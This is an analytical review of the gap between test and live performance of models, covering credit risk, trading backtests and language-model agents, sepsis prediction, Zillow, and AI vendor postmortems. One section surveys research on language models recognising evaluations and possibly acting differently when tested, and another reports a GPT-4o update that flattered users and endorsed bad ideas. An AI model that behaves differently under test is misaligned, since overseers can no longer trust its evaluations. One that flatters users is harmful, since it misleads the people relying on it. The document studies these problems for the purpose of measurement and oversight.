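Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation between inputs and income changes from place to place because some inputs are missing. Local economic conditions affect income, for example, but the census records do not contain them. To find out where more data would help, they fitted one model to each place and looked for people whose predictions differed between the two models. For California and Puerto Rico, these were mostly college-educated people in business and education jobs. A bank could use the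 same approach to decide which applicants to study before it lends in a new market.

Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how they divided people. Many of Gardner and colleagues' tasks separate people by characteristics such as race, insurance type or disability. When Liu and colleagues divided familiar data sets by race and sex, a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself, so the relation between inputs and outcome differed little between the groups. A different mix of people and a change in that relation can each alter how often the outcome occurs, so the link between the outcome's frequency and the gap does not show which of them produced the gap.

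Later work has not fully resolved the question. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended WhyShift to eight data sets and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common type, and robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The same group created WhyShift, so this is not an independent check. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2, a pretrained neural network for tables, with the tree-based method XGBoost on nine data sets from both collections. Both models were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift, but the two types of shift were tested on different data sets, some of which may simply have been harder to predict.

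*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) removed this ambiguity by keeping the inputs fixed and swapping the outcome labels according to a rule. On nine of ten data sets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, while the AUC of a detector that used no outcomes stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. On the tenth, the detector reacted to a slight change in the inputs accidentally caused by sampling. These results agree with the theoretical limit on monitoring without outcomes, though lenders are unlikely to encounter a shift this strong.

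### Credit data split by time

Out-of-time tests come closer to a bank's situation. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) ran one with 1.35 million loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. Tiwari trained the model on loans made between 2007 and 2016, used 2017 loans to decide when to stop training, and kept 2018 loans for the final test.

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved from its baseline, here the 2007–2016 loans. The PSI for card utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower is using, more than tripled between 2017 and 2018, but the model's ranking ability did not change.

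| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI of card utilisation | 0.097 | 0.331 |
| PSI of interest rate | 0.074 | 0.153 |
| Default rate | 23.1% | 15.8% |
| AUC | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Defaults that the model flagged | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Flagged loans that defaulted | 35.4% | 26.0% |

The lower default rate explains the drop in the last row, which could be mistaken for a serious decline in the model. In 2017 the model flagged 67.2% of the loans that defaulted and about 36.9% of those that did not default. If both shares had stayed the same in 2018, the lower default rate alone would have reduced the figure in the last row to 25.4%, slightly below the 26.0% that Tiwari measured. A bank that monitored only the PSI or only this figure could have rebuilt the model unnecessarily. Tiwari also warns that the PSI does not establish that a model has degraded.

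Although its ranking was steady, the model was not very informative. Tiwari measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Lower scores are better. After calibration, the model scored 0.1273. Predicting the average 2018 default rate for every borrower would have scored 0.1327, only about 4% worse.

The 15.8% default rate in the 2018 test set may also differ a good deal from the rate among all loans made that year, because Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off. Leaving out unfinished loans affects the newest ones most, and the 2018 test set has 56,311 loans, compared with 169,300 for 2017.

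*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* also used LendingClub loans, but tested a period in which defaults rose. It trained three kinds of model on about 135,000 loans from 2013 and applied them to 293,000 from 2016. The recorded default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. All three models had a slightly higher AUC on the later loans. Their predicted probabilities were too low, but a label-shift correction removed most of the error, though changes other than label shift could produce the same pattern.

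To check whether the relation had changed, the audit trained new models on 2016 loans and compared them with the old ones on other 2016 loans. If the relation had changed a lot, the new models should have ranked borrowers much better. Their AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher.

The audit then measured how large a change this check could detect. It altered 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the 2016 outcomes, using a rule based on borrowers' debts and credit scores. The new models' advantage grew each time, but it passed the preset margin only at 9.2%, and only for one of the three kinds of model. A smaller change in the real loans could have gone unnoticed. The cause of the higher default rate is also unknown, because the data leave out unfinished loans and do not give each loan's length or the date its outcome was recorded.

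In both studies, ranking held up when the default rate moved by more than 7 points, once up and once down. But the studies cover a single lender, and their models had AUCs between about 0.61 and 0.71, so they had limited ranking ability to lose. A bank with a stronger model or a different kind of customer could see a different pattern.

### Known causes in simulated loans

Wang simulated loans so that the cause of each fall in the KS statistic was known. With real loans, nobody can check whether an explanation for lower performance is correct. The method estimates what KS would have been in the old period if the old loans had looked like the current ones.

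Wang starts with the lender's products, removing those that exist in only one of the two periods and then reweighting the old loans so that the remaining products have their current shares. In one simulation, the model separated good and bad borrowers well on one product, but that product shrank from 70% of loans to 30%, and KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. Reweighting the old loans reproduced nearly all of this fall, leaving a difference of 1.5%. In another simulation, the lender dropped one product and introduced a harder one, and KS fell from 68.9% to 55.0%. Within the product common to both periods, the difference was 1.4%. Rebuilding the model would not have addressed the cause in either case.

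If a large difference remains, the method also reweights the old loans to match the current borrowers' characteristics. Wang tested this step on a model whose scores had become less informative while the borrowers' characteristics stayed the same. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. After reweighting, KS on the old loans was 75.4%, so a different mix of borrowers explained none of the fall. The method correctly flagged the model for review.

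In that last simulation, the characteristics had the same distribution in both periods, so the second model, which supplies the weights, should have been unable to distinguish old loans from new ones. Its AUC should have been about 0.5 but was 0.644, probably because it had learned accidental differences between the samples. This did little harm here, but with fewer loans or more inputs the same mistake could produce misleading weights.

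### Language models that recognise a test

Language models have a possible cause of this gap that ordinary credit models do not. Test conversations often look different from real ones, and a language model may detect the difference. If it then behaves differently in tests, the results will be a poor predictor of live performance, even when the tasks are the same.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts of chats and of agents at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. The AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial model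 families, the newest model tested did best, so later models may do better still.

Some of this success may have come from the choice of transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so simply labeling every chat a test and everything else real would have given an AUC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that the scores for real transcripts depended partly on which model had written the replies, and they corrected for some of this effect.

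A model that can answer a question about tests does not necessarily think about them unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined models' internal activity. In all six models, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7. The models therefore contain this information, but the result does not show that they use it.

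Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed, according to the research review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they could make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that recognition can drive behaviour, but this model had been trained to respond that way. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, also argues that safety claims based on tests need to specify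 which kind of awareness was measured.

A high recognition score makes a model's test results harder to trust, but does not alone mean that they are wrong. In one case the review describes, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Developers can look for warning signs by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check of how often the Beam model said outright that it was in a test. The rate was about the same in tests as in real use, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its safety rules. The report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so, which means a low rate offers only limited reassurance.

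### Repeated questions, different answers

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, even when the model hasn't changed. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions from banks' annual reports, writing client messages in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each task 16 times per model and setting, for a total of 480 runs, and counted answers as consistent only if the text was identical.

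The first runs used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Two small models gave identical answers every time. On questions about annual reports, two larger models were consistent in 75% and 56% of runs, and the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, in 12.5%, or two runs out of 16. At a temperature of 0.2, database queries remained stable, but consistency on the annual reports fell to between 25% and 75%.

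Khatchadourian and Franco trace much of the variation at zero temperature to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. If two possible next words are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. They cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model at zero temperature produced 80 different answers.

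Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but their evidence is thin. The five models differ in more than size, and the study left out the leading closed models. Sixteen identical answers out of 16 are also compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%. More importantly, requiring identical text is stricter than a bank may need, since two differently worded answers can contain the same figures and lead to the same loan decision. It also doesn't ensure accuracy, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

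Variation between runs matters most when it changes whether an answer is right. Khatchadourian and Franco cite earlier work in which Baldwin and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs at zero temperature. A bank that asks each test question once cannot see this variation. Repeating the questions and comparing the figures, sources and final decisions would show how much of a later difference in performance could arise without any change in customers or data.

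## Records from deployed systems

The most direct comparisons of test and live results come from finance. Developers backtest a trading strategy by running its rules on past prices and adding up what it would have earned. Once the strategy is live, they can compare each trading day's result with the backtest, whereas the bank in the loan example waits a year for its first complete outcomes.

### Trading strategies before and after launch

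Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of its returns. A strategy with a volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 earns, on average, 12 percentage points a year more than the safe investment.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) studied 215 "alternative beta" strategies sold by 15 investment banks. These strategies follow fixed rules meant to profit from a known market pattern, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that the backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 live. The abstract of the 2017 paper, reproduced by Alpha Architect (2018), puts the median fall at 73%. Only 18 strategies did at least as well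 live as in their backtests, and 65 did worse than a safe investment.

The financial crisis could have caused some of this fall. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the median fall was still 62% when the comparison covered only the three years on either side of each launch. This shorter window does not fully exclude the effects of the crisis, because 96 of the strategies went live between 2005 and 2009. The same summary reports that the most complex strategies fell about 30 percentage points further than the simplest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because strategies with more adjustable settings are easier to overfit.

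The best of many backtests may only be lucky, like the best score on a reused test set. Over 10.7 years, the measured ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1/√10.7, or 0.31. The best of 100 unrelated worthless strategies would typically show a ratio of about 0.8, and the best of 10,000 about 1.2. So luck alone could explain the typical backtest only if the banks had tried thousands of quite different rules for each one they sold.

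*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, an online platform for developing trading strategies. It compared each algorithm's backtest with at least six months of results on later prices. The more backtests a developer had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio, so it was almost useless for choosing between algorithms. Volatility and the largest past loss were more informative. Because the later results were also simulated, the study is a cleaner test of overfitting than of the costs and delays of real trading.

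In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) offers a different explanation for the fall, based on 1,726 rules-based strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. With returns rescaled to a volatility of 10%, the strategies earned an average of 4.1% above the safe rate in the 12 months before launch and 1.0% in the 12 months after. Relative to others of the same type, strategies with strong backtests did hardly better after launch than those with weak ones. Returns fell by over four percentage points more when a launch followed an unusually good period for that type of strategy than when it followed an unusually bad one.

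If Liu is right, much of the fall came from the end of a period of strong returns shared by similar strategies, and better testing of the individual strategy would not have prevented it. Huang, Song and Xiang studied exchange-traded funds built on similar rules and blamed data mining in the backtests, according to InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don't live up to the backtesting*. Both explanations may be right, since Liu's main comparison uses only the last year before launch, when a period of strong returns matters most, while Suhonen and colleagues' backtests averaged more than ten years.

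Nobody outside the banks sees the strategies they tested but never launched. Liu argues that the measured fall in performance is therefore a lower bound. It is at least as plausible that the measured fall is an overestimate. If banks launch the candidates with the best backtests, some of which were lucky, the performance of these strategies will fall further than the average candidate's would have. Liu found no sign that banks timed launches to a strategy's own peak, which counts against one version of this argument. The returns also exclude trading costs, so investors probably earned less than the reported returns. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

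### Language-model traders after their training cutoff

Researchers now also backtest agents that use a language model to decide what to buy and sell. The model's training data may include information about the prices it is supposed to predict. This is possible only for prices from before the model's training cutoff, the date when those data end.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. They compared two quarters of 2021 with two quarters of 2024, chosen because the market rose by about 13% to 14% in each period. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 period. When the team altered the prices and news shown to the agents, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

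This suggests memorisation but does not prove it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a fall in performance after the cutoff cannot by itself identify memorisation, because market conditions also change. Two periods can differ even when their overall market returns are similar. An agent can also ignore altered news because it buys nearly everything.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Jackson Wang, 2026) separates the effect of memory from that of market conditions more convincingly. Agents decided whether to trade before 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. Each agent made every decision twice, once with the company's name and the dates shown and once with both hidden. Market conditions were the same for both decisions, so any difference between them must come from how the model used the name and dates.

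| | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Return per announcement, agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash, names shown | +0.33% | −0.26% |
| Gain from showing that agent the names | +0.30 points | −0.22 points |
| Direction of price move guessed correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna, given only company and dates | 59.2% | 53.3% |

The first gain of 0.30 points is well outside what chance would produce. The drop in the last row is less certain than it looks, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff and a difference of 6 points could be chance. The stronger evidence is that the model traded on 173 of the earlier announcements and on none of the later ones.

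Memory did not inflate every result. For the other three models with enough data, showing the name changed the return by at most 0.07 points, both before and after the cutoff. When agents chose which shares to buy after bad news, the benefit of seeing company names did not generally shrink after the cutoff, perhaps because it helps to know what kind of company's shares have fallen. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a 2026 survey, describes one study in which the model forecast better when it had probably seen the outcome, an advantage that disappeared after the cutoff. In another study in that survey, hiding company names improved returns even in the training period, because the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its analysis. *MemTrial* (2026) found that a language model beat an equally weighted portfolio by 0.08 percentage points a month before its cutoff and trailed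 it by the same amount afterwards, a difference too small to rule out chance over 21 months.

A backtest can also trade on news that had not yet been published. In a companion benchmark, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, which let it trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news that came out later that evening. It lost 0.07% per trade when each headline was released at its minute of publication and trades were made at the next market opening. No amount of extra historical data would reveal this mismatch between test inputs and live inputs.

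In the same benchmark, none of 91 runs of six models earned a significant return beyond what exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single impressive backtest is weak evidence of skill. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 trading studies and found that none fully addressed when information became available or what the model could remember. Of the 16 studies where the model's memory was relevant, 11 reported nothing about it.

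Live trading removes these leaks. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that some agents made money in real time and often beat a buy-and-hold strategy, but no agent or model was consistently best. A profit over a short live period can come from a rising market or from luck.

The developers of two deployed fleets found no such edge. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 user-funded accounts that traded cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, and 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. The second fleet traded at live prices, mostly with simulated money. In one week of August 2026, 15% of its active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders' accounts on the same exchange. Real results would probably have been worse, because the simulation ignored the effect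 of trades on the price and closed losing positions later than the exchange would have.

This record cannot show a gap between testing and live use because there was no matching backtest. It does show that some of the losses came from agents borrowing as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones, with a median position five times the money behind it in both. Losses forced 0.7% of positions to close in the calmest sixth, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. A risk setting chosen by users strongly affected how much the agents borrowed, so replacing the language model might not have fixed the problem.

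### A sepsis model and a test with 307,038 calls

Hospitals provide an older example of a measured gap. Epic, a supplier of medical records software, sold US hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

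The drop has several possible causes. Epic had built the model on records from three other health systems between 2013 and 2015 and had used a different definition of sepsis, so the hospital, the period and the outcome all changed at once. In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, adopted a more standard definition and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use.

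In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found another problem with the original model. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors had often recognised the illness and begun treatment before then. When the team left out predictions made after treatment began, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from the doctors' own actions, such as ordering tests and drugs. A hospital that measured only the AUC would have missed this unless it also recorded when treatment began.

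The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation gap in general-purpose AI, where pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. It also reports that reliable safety testing has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

A very large test does not necessarily close this gap. Hippocratic AI, which makes voice agents that talk to patients, had 6,234 US clinicians evaluate 307,038 calls, according to *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025). The company describes these as test calls by clinicians it had hired, so they were not conversations with patients, despite the paper's title. Clinicians know what information an agent needs and may describe symptoms more clearly than a sick person would. The company also counts more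 than 1.85 million patient calls with earlier versions of its system. Comparing error rates between those calls and the test calls would measure the gap directly. The company gives patient satisfaction scores of 8.72 out of 10 for one version and 8.95 for the next, but these do not measure the gap directly.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Companies usually publish detailed accounts of failures that customers or investors have already noticed. They rarely report a fault that a monitor catches within an hour. Case reports can show how failures escape testing, but they overrepresent failures that monitoring missed and failures that lasted a long time.

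Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to make light repairs and resell them within months. In 2021 the company reported that its public valuations had a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Those valuations estimated a home's current price, but the buying business depended on what the home would sell for several months later. Zillow aimed to come within about two percentage points of breaking even on each home, so a modest forecasting error could turn a small profit into a loss.

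In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the ones it already had. On 2 November it told shareholders in a letter that it would close its home-buying business. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. It wrote off $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. The warning sign was this gap between purchase prices and updated resale estimates, which became public one to four months after the purchases. Zillow closed the business without adding new checks to it.

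According to the letter, Zillow's model failed to forecast prices accurately, and its errors in both directions were larger than the company had thought possible. A company can lose money even when its forecasts are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model values half of all homes 5% too high and the other half 5% too low. If 60% of the owners with high offers accept and 20% of those with low offers do, the company overpays by 2.5% on average, even though a test on all homes would show an average error of zero.

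Business decisions made the loss larger. In November 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the business, that Zillow had raised its offers to win more homes and had restricted its pricing experts' ability to lower them. If so, some of the overpayment came from adjustments to the model's output. Zillow also bought three times as many homes as it sold in a quarter when it lacked the workers to prepare them for sale. Each month of delay lengthened the period the price forecast had to cover and increased the company's exposure to a slowing market.

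Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival, stayed in the business and took no comparable loss that quarter, which suggests that Zillow's loss was not inevitable in the 2021 market. A year later, Opendoor wrote down its stock of homes by $573 million as the housing market weakened, so its methods had not removed the risk.

Zillow's forecasts were worse than it had planned for, but management decided how much money to stake on them and how little room to leave for error. The model was therefore only one cause of the failure, though this is still a case of model risk.

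### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger or impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025).

The new version did well in standard tests before release, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some staff who tested it by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and gave the numerical results more weight than the testers' doubts. It later suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

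Users' reactions and OpenAI's own checks made the problem clear by 27 April, two days after release. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, and give more weight to manual testing.

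The trial with users was closer to live use than any fixed test set, but it measured whether people liked the answers. Flattery can raise that measure while making the answers worse. A larger trial with the same measure would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. The expert testers had noticed something before release, so part of the failure was in how OpenAI weighed its evidence.

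### Anthropic's reports on Claude

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when its Claude models gave worse answers, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) and *An Update on Recent Claude Code Quality Reports* (April 2026). The second concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both attribute the worse answers to software and settings around the models.

| Fault | Began | First fix | Days |
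|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| A server setting produced stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
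| Claude Code repeatedly discarded its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| New instructions made answers too brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In 2025, users complained about a decline in Claude's responses before Anthropic's tests detected a problem. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had encountered problems. Three overlapping faults caused the decline, and they affected different models and servers, so the complaints seemed inconsistent.

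The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, which made it hard to detect in average scores. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and the fault lowers this to 60% for the affected requests. The overall rate then falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a test would need about 250,000 questions for that drop to equal two standard errors. Affected users could notice the fault more easily because the system tended to keep sending their requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic then changed how it distributed traffic, which made the fault worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests.

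Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating users' complaints. These measures suit faults in the servers, but the 2026 faults arose in the programming tool and its instructions. Again, the company did not at first reproduce the problems users reported through its own use and tests.

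In one of the 2026 changes, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waits that made the tool appear frozen. It reversed the decision when users said they preferred better answers. The model followed its setting, so calling this a model failure would be misleading. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed code reviews and automated tests. It began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which short tests are unlikely to include.

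Anthropic had tested the instructions for shorter answers internally for several weeks without seeing a decline. When it later removed instructions one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. The company said it would run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changed these instructions, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version of the tool.

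## Stress tests for edge cases

One of the Claude Code faults appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Average test scores reveal little about edge cases like this, meaning rare or extreme inputs and situations that ordinary test data hardly contain. If one loan applicant in 1,000 has a credit history from abroad and the model gets every such case wrong, these cases add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate. A stress test looks for such failures by running the model on deliberately hard or unusual cases. (Banks also use the term for tests of whether their capital would survive a recession, which are a different exercise.)

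### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a bank tests a chatbot that answers questions about loans, and all 3,000 test conversations go well. The chatbot's true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

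The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, so the bank can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

The rule holds only if the tests resemble live use. Suppose 1% of conversations concern a loan whose borrower has died. A random sample of 3,000 conversations contains about 30 of these, and even if all 30 pass, the failure rate on that subject could still be as high as about 10%. If 300 such tests all passed, the upper bound would be 1%. Testers therefore collect more rare cases than a random sample would contain, but the raw failure rate on such a collection no longer estimates the live failure rate.

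Repeating the same tests doesn't help much either. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, but used only 90 prompts. This measures the failure rate on those prompts precisely but leaves other prompts largely untested. The paper forecasts failures after release by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. It uses three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts missing refusals and gibberish.

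A clean record also means little if the checker misses failures. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran AI agents 2,160 times on simulated airline and retail tasks. In 11 runs, the agent made a database change that the rules forbade. A language model acting as judge passed 10 or 11 of these runs, depending on the information it had, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change had occurred with whether one was expected. If a checker catches only one failure in 11, the true failure rate could still be about 1.1% after 3,000 apparently clean tests.

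Tests of single steps are harder still to interpret. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who wants to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with four steps. The developer tests each step ten times from a prepared starting point, and the agent fails all 40 times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempted steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempted steps. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in live use than from the prepared starting point, and the tests do not check this.

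### Designing a stress test

Testers and the people who use the model start by listing what could go wrong. A bank's underwriters know which applications tend to arrive incomplete, and its collections staff know which borrowers default unexpectedly. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), a framework from Google, organises this list around "critical user journeys", which describe a user, a goal and the steps the user takes, including common kinds of misuse. In lending, one journey might be an underwriter reviewing a self-employed applicant whose income records are missing two months. The model might treat the missing months as zero income, or the underwriter might trust the score without noticing the gap.

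The testers then collect or write cases for each failure on the list and decide what a correct result would be. They also set the pass limits before testing, because after seeing the results they might choose limits the model happens to meet. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues advise against universal cut-offs and want developers and clinicians to agree on limits that fit the risk of each product. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when organisations can rely on AI agents, chooses its threshold on one set of cases and keeps it fixed when testing on another 375.

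Testers should also record what they have not tested. Raman and colleagues propose a "BenchmarkCard", on which a test's designers record who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, and whether a person makes the final decision. Anyone who wants to rely on the test then marks which of these conditions hold in their setting. For the medical benchmark on which language models scored 95%, Raman and colleagues marked four of five conditions as failing in real use and the fifth as holding only partially. A bank's card might state that the tests included no loans above $50,000 and no applicants under 21.

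Finally, the results should limit how people use the model. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) reports that banks keep a rejected model out of use until its developers have resolved the validators' concerns. A bank can also approve a model for salaried applicants and send everyone else to an underwriter. *READY or Not* divides cases by a score, accepting the system's answer above the threshold and sending the rest to a person:

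overall success = share accepted × success among accepted + share reviewed × success of reviewers

If the bank accepts 80% of the answers and 96% of those are right, and reviewers get 90% of the remaining cases right, overall success is 94.8%. If reviewers get only 70% right, it falls to 90.8%. *READY or Not* measures success among the accepted cases but assumes the reviewers' success rate, so a bank would need to test its underwriters on the difficult cases too.

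### Types of test for a credit model

| Test | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | Compare predicted and actual defaults among self-employed borrowers | The model predicts 6% and 11% default |
| A change that should not matter | Write an employer's name with "Ltd" in place of "Limited" | The predicted risk changes |
| A change that should matter | Double the applicant's existing debt and leave the rest alone | The predicted risk stays the same or falls |
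| An extreme or missing value | Delete the income, or make it negative | The model returns an ordinary-looking score |
| A past crisis | Score loans from 2006 and 2007 using only what the bank knew then | Far more borrowers default than predicted |
| An invented scenario | Cut the income of every construction worker by 30% | The predictions hardly move |
| A search for the weakest region | Have a program look for combinations of inputs with many errors | Errors are much more common among, say, large loans to people with short credit histories |

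Testers can change an input and check the prediction without waiting for outcomes, because they know roughly how the prediction should respond. They can run thousands of these tests in a day, but the tests show only whether predictions are sensible. For example, cutting builders' incomes in the test data shows what the model would predict in a building slump, but not how many builders would default. Loans from a past crisis have real outcomes, but there have been few crises, and the next one may hit different borrowers or products the bank did not sell last time.

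Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, recommend investigating extreme values before removing them. A negative credit score must be an error, but a very high income may be real. Their paper draws on more than a decade of model risk management in banks and describes three groups of tests that validators use: weak-region detection, robustness to noise, and resilience to shift. Its credit examples are illustrations, not measured results.

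**Weak-region detection.** Validators break down a model's errors by inputs such as loan type, credit score and loan-to-value ratio (the size of a loan relative to the property's value). They can also use an algorithm to cluster similar borrowers, which may reveal groups nobody thought to check. They then look for where the errors concentrate. In one of Sudjianto and Zhang's illustrations, a model works well for credit scores between 600 and 750 but poorly below 500 and above 800. If the errors in a region are high even on the training data, the model is probably too simple there, and a richer model could fix the problem. If they are low on the training data but high on the test data, the model is probably overfitted, and a richer model would probably make the problem worse.

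A search through many regions will also turn up false alarms. Suppose a model's true error rate is 7% everywhere, and validators divide 10,000 test loans into 100 regions of 100. The worst region will typically show an error rate of about 14% by chance alone. Validators can guard against this by searching one half of the test data for suspicious regions and checking those regions on the other half.

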